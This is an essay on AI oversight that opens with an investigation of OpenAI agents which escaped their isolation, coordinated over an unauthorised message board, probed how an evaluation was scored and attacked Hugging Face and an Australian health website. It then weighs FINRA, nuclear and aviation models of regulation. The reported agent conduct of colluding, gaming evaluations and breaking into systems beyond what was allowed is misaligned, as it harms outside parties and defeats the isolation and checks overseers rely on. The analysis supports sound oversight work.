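METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that misbehave, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, described how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying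 to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

A developer needs this sort of detail to decide what to fix. The agents were studying the scoring and helping each other, so OpenAI had to address how it rewards agents and keeps them apart, as well as how it hides the answers. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had only been looking for them.

A rival testing OpenAI's products would probably have missed the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure. OpenAI found that this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the setup used for ChatGPT. If, for example, the internal agents broke into infrastructure in 5% of runs, the product would do so in less than 0.05%. A rival that ran the product 1,000 times would then have at least a 60% chance of seeing no break-ins (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

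METR and Redwood began work after the attack, when Hugging Face had already made the incident public. Their reports show that outsiders can reconstruct what happened when a developer opens its records to them. The embedded evaluators will have the harder job of noticing problems that no one has yet pointed out to them.

### Commitments to governments

On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced a joint text on AI security after an online meeting organised by President Macron. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews (2026) reports that the developers pledged to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

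The text does not create a body to check any of this. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The directory could still help a joint review by putting results from several developers in one place. Readers could compare the results only if the developers ran similar tests and reported them in similar ways. The developers would also need to agree on what is sensitive, or each could withhold its worst results as sensitive.

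A day later, the Australian government announced plans for a regulator with legal powers, alongside the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian health website. Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, or face "significant penalties". The law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of the models covered. If Parliament passes such a law, a bad finding could lead to financial penalties or loss of access to the Australian market, neither of which the voluntary arrangements can impose.

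### Borrowing from finance, nuclear power and aviation

The planned authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that inspects American brokers and writes rules for them. FINRA gets most of its funding from member fees and can fine members or expel them from the industry. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

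An authority owned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would copy FINRA's ownership structure but lack the legal powers that make FINRA effective. A developer could refuse to join, or leave after a bad result, and go on selling its models. No agency would check whether the authority was too lenient to its founders or too harsh on their competitors. The authority would also have less protection under competition law than FINRA has.

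FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows why the supervisor matters, because without the SEC its reform would have been left to the dealers it was supposed to police. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. These dealers had a great deal of influence over the association. In 1996 the SEC found that it had failed to police them properly, and the association agreed to separate its regulatory work from the running of the market.

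The best-known proposal modeled on nuclear oversight concerns governments more than companies. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors compare the nuclear material at a site with what the state has declared, and its board can report the state to the UN Security Council. This works partly because uranium and plutonium are scarce, physical and measurable. A developer can copy a model's weights to another computer and still have the original. Inspectors could count AI chips, but that would not show whether a model is dangerous or whether the developer has followed its safety framework.

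The American nuclear operators' institute is a closer match, though it had a strong regulator behind it and members that hardly competed for customers.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify governments' oversight of AI instead of certifying companies. One of its models was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states supervise their airlines. An advantage is that foreign inspectors would not need to see a developer's secrets. At present, though, inspectors would find little to audit in the United States, where the accord leaves supervision largely to the companies.

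Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared the developers to airlines, which share reports of near misses. Airlines can learn a lot from one another because they fly the same types of aircraft for decades, whereas a new AI model may be obsolete within months. A system for sharing incidents also can't help with incidents that the developer has not noticed. A plane crash is impossible to overlook, but OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

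Bogen warned that outside assessment has repeatedly fallen short in finance and aviation. In aviation, the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI auditor that relies on the developer's staff for its tests could make the same mistake.

The objections to the FINRA model are easier to answer than those to the nuclear one. Congress could make membership compulsory and appoint a supervisor, but no law can make an AI model's weights as easy to count as plutonium. Even a good copy of FINRA would need rules to enforce, and AI developers still disagree about how to tell when a model is dangerous. FINRA's inspectors mostly check conduct that the industry understands, such as whether a broker has misled a client.

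### Whether any of them compares frameworks

None of these bodies is explicitly tasked with comparing developers' safety frameworks. The planned authority comes closest, because it would specify how developers should carry out their existing promises. To do that for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its staff would have to work out how OpenAI's "High" capability relates to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level". This is translation, one of the three senses of compatibility, though the staff would perhaps do it only for the founders' frameworks.

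The authority's reported tasks do not cover the other two senses. It could certify that two developers each keep their promises without asking whether a competitor clause lets one weaken its safeguards in response to the other, or what either would do if the other announced a halt. The external auditors under the accord are even less likely to ask these questions, since each works for one company and checks that company's controls.

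The European Commission's AI Office receives the frameworks of developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so it can compare unpublished versions. But its job is to judge each developer against the code, and a framework can satisfy the code and still work poorly alongside a competitor's.

METR is in the best position to make the comparison. It already compares the published frameworks, and its staff will have access inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. They may learn, for example, how quickly each company could stop a training run and what its managers believe about the other company's safeguards. But METR presumably has to keep each company's secrets from the other, and neither agreement, as reported, includes a joint assessment. The companies could both agree to let METR answer a few specific questions about how their frameworks interact, without sharing the evidence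 behind its answers.
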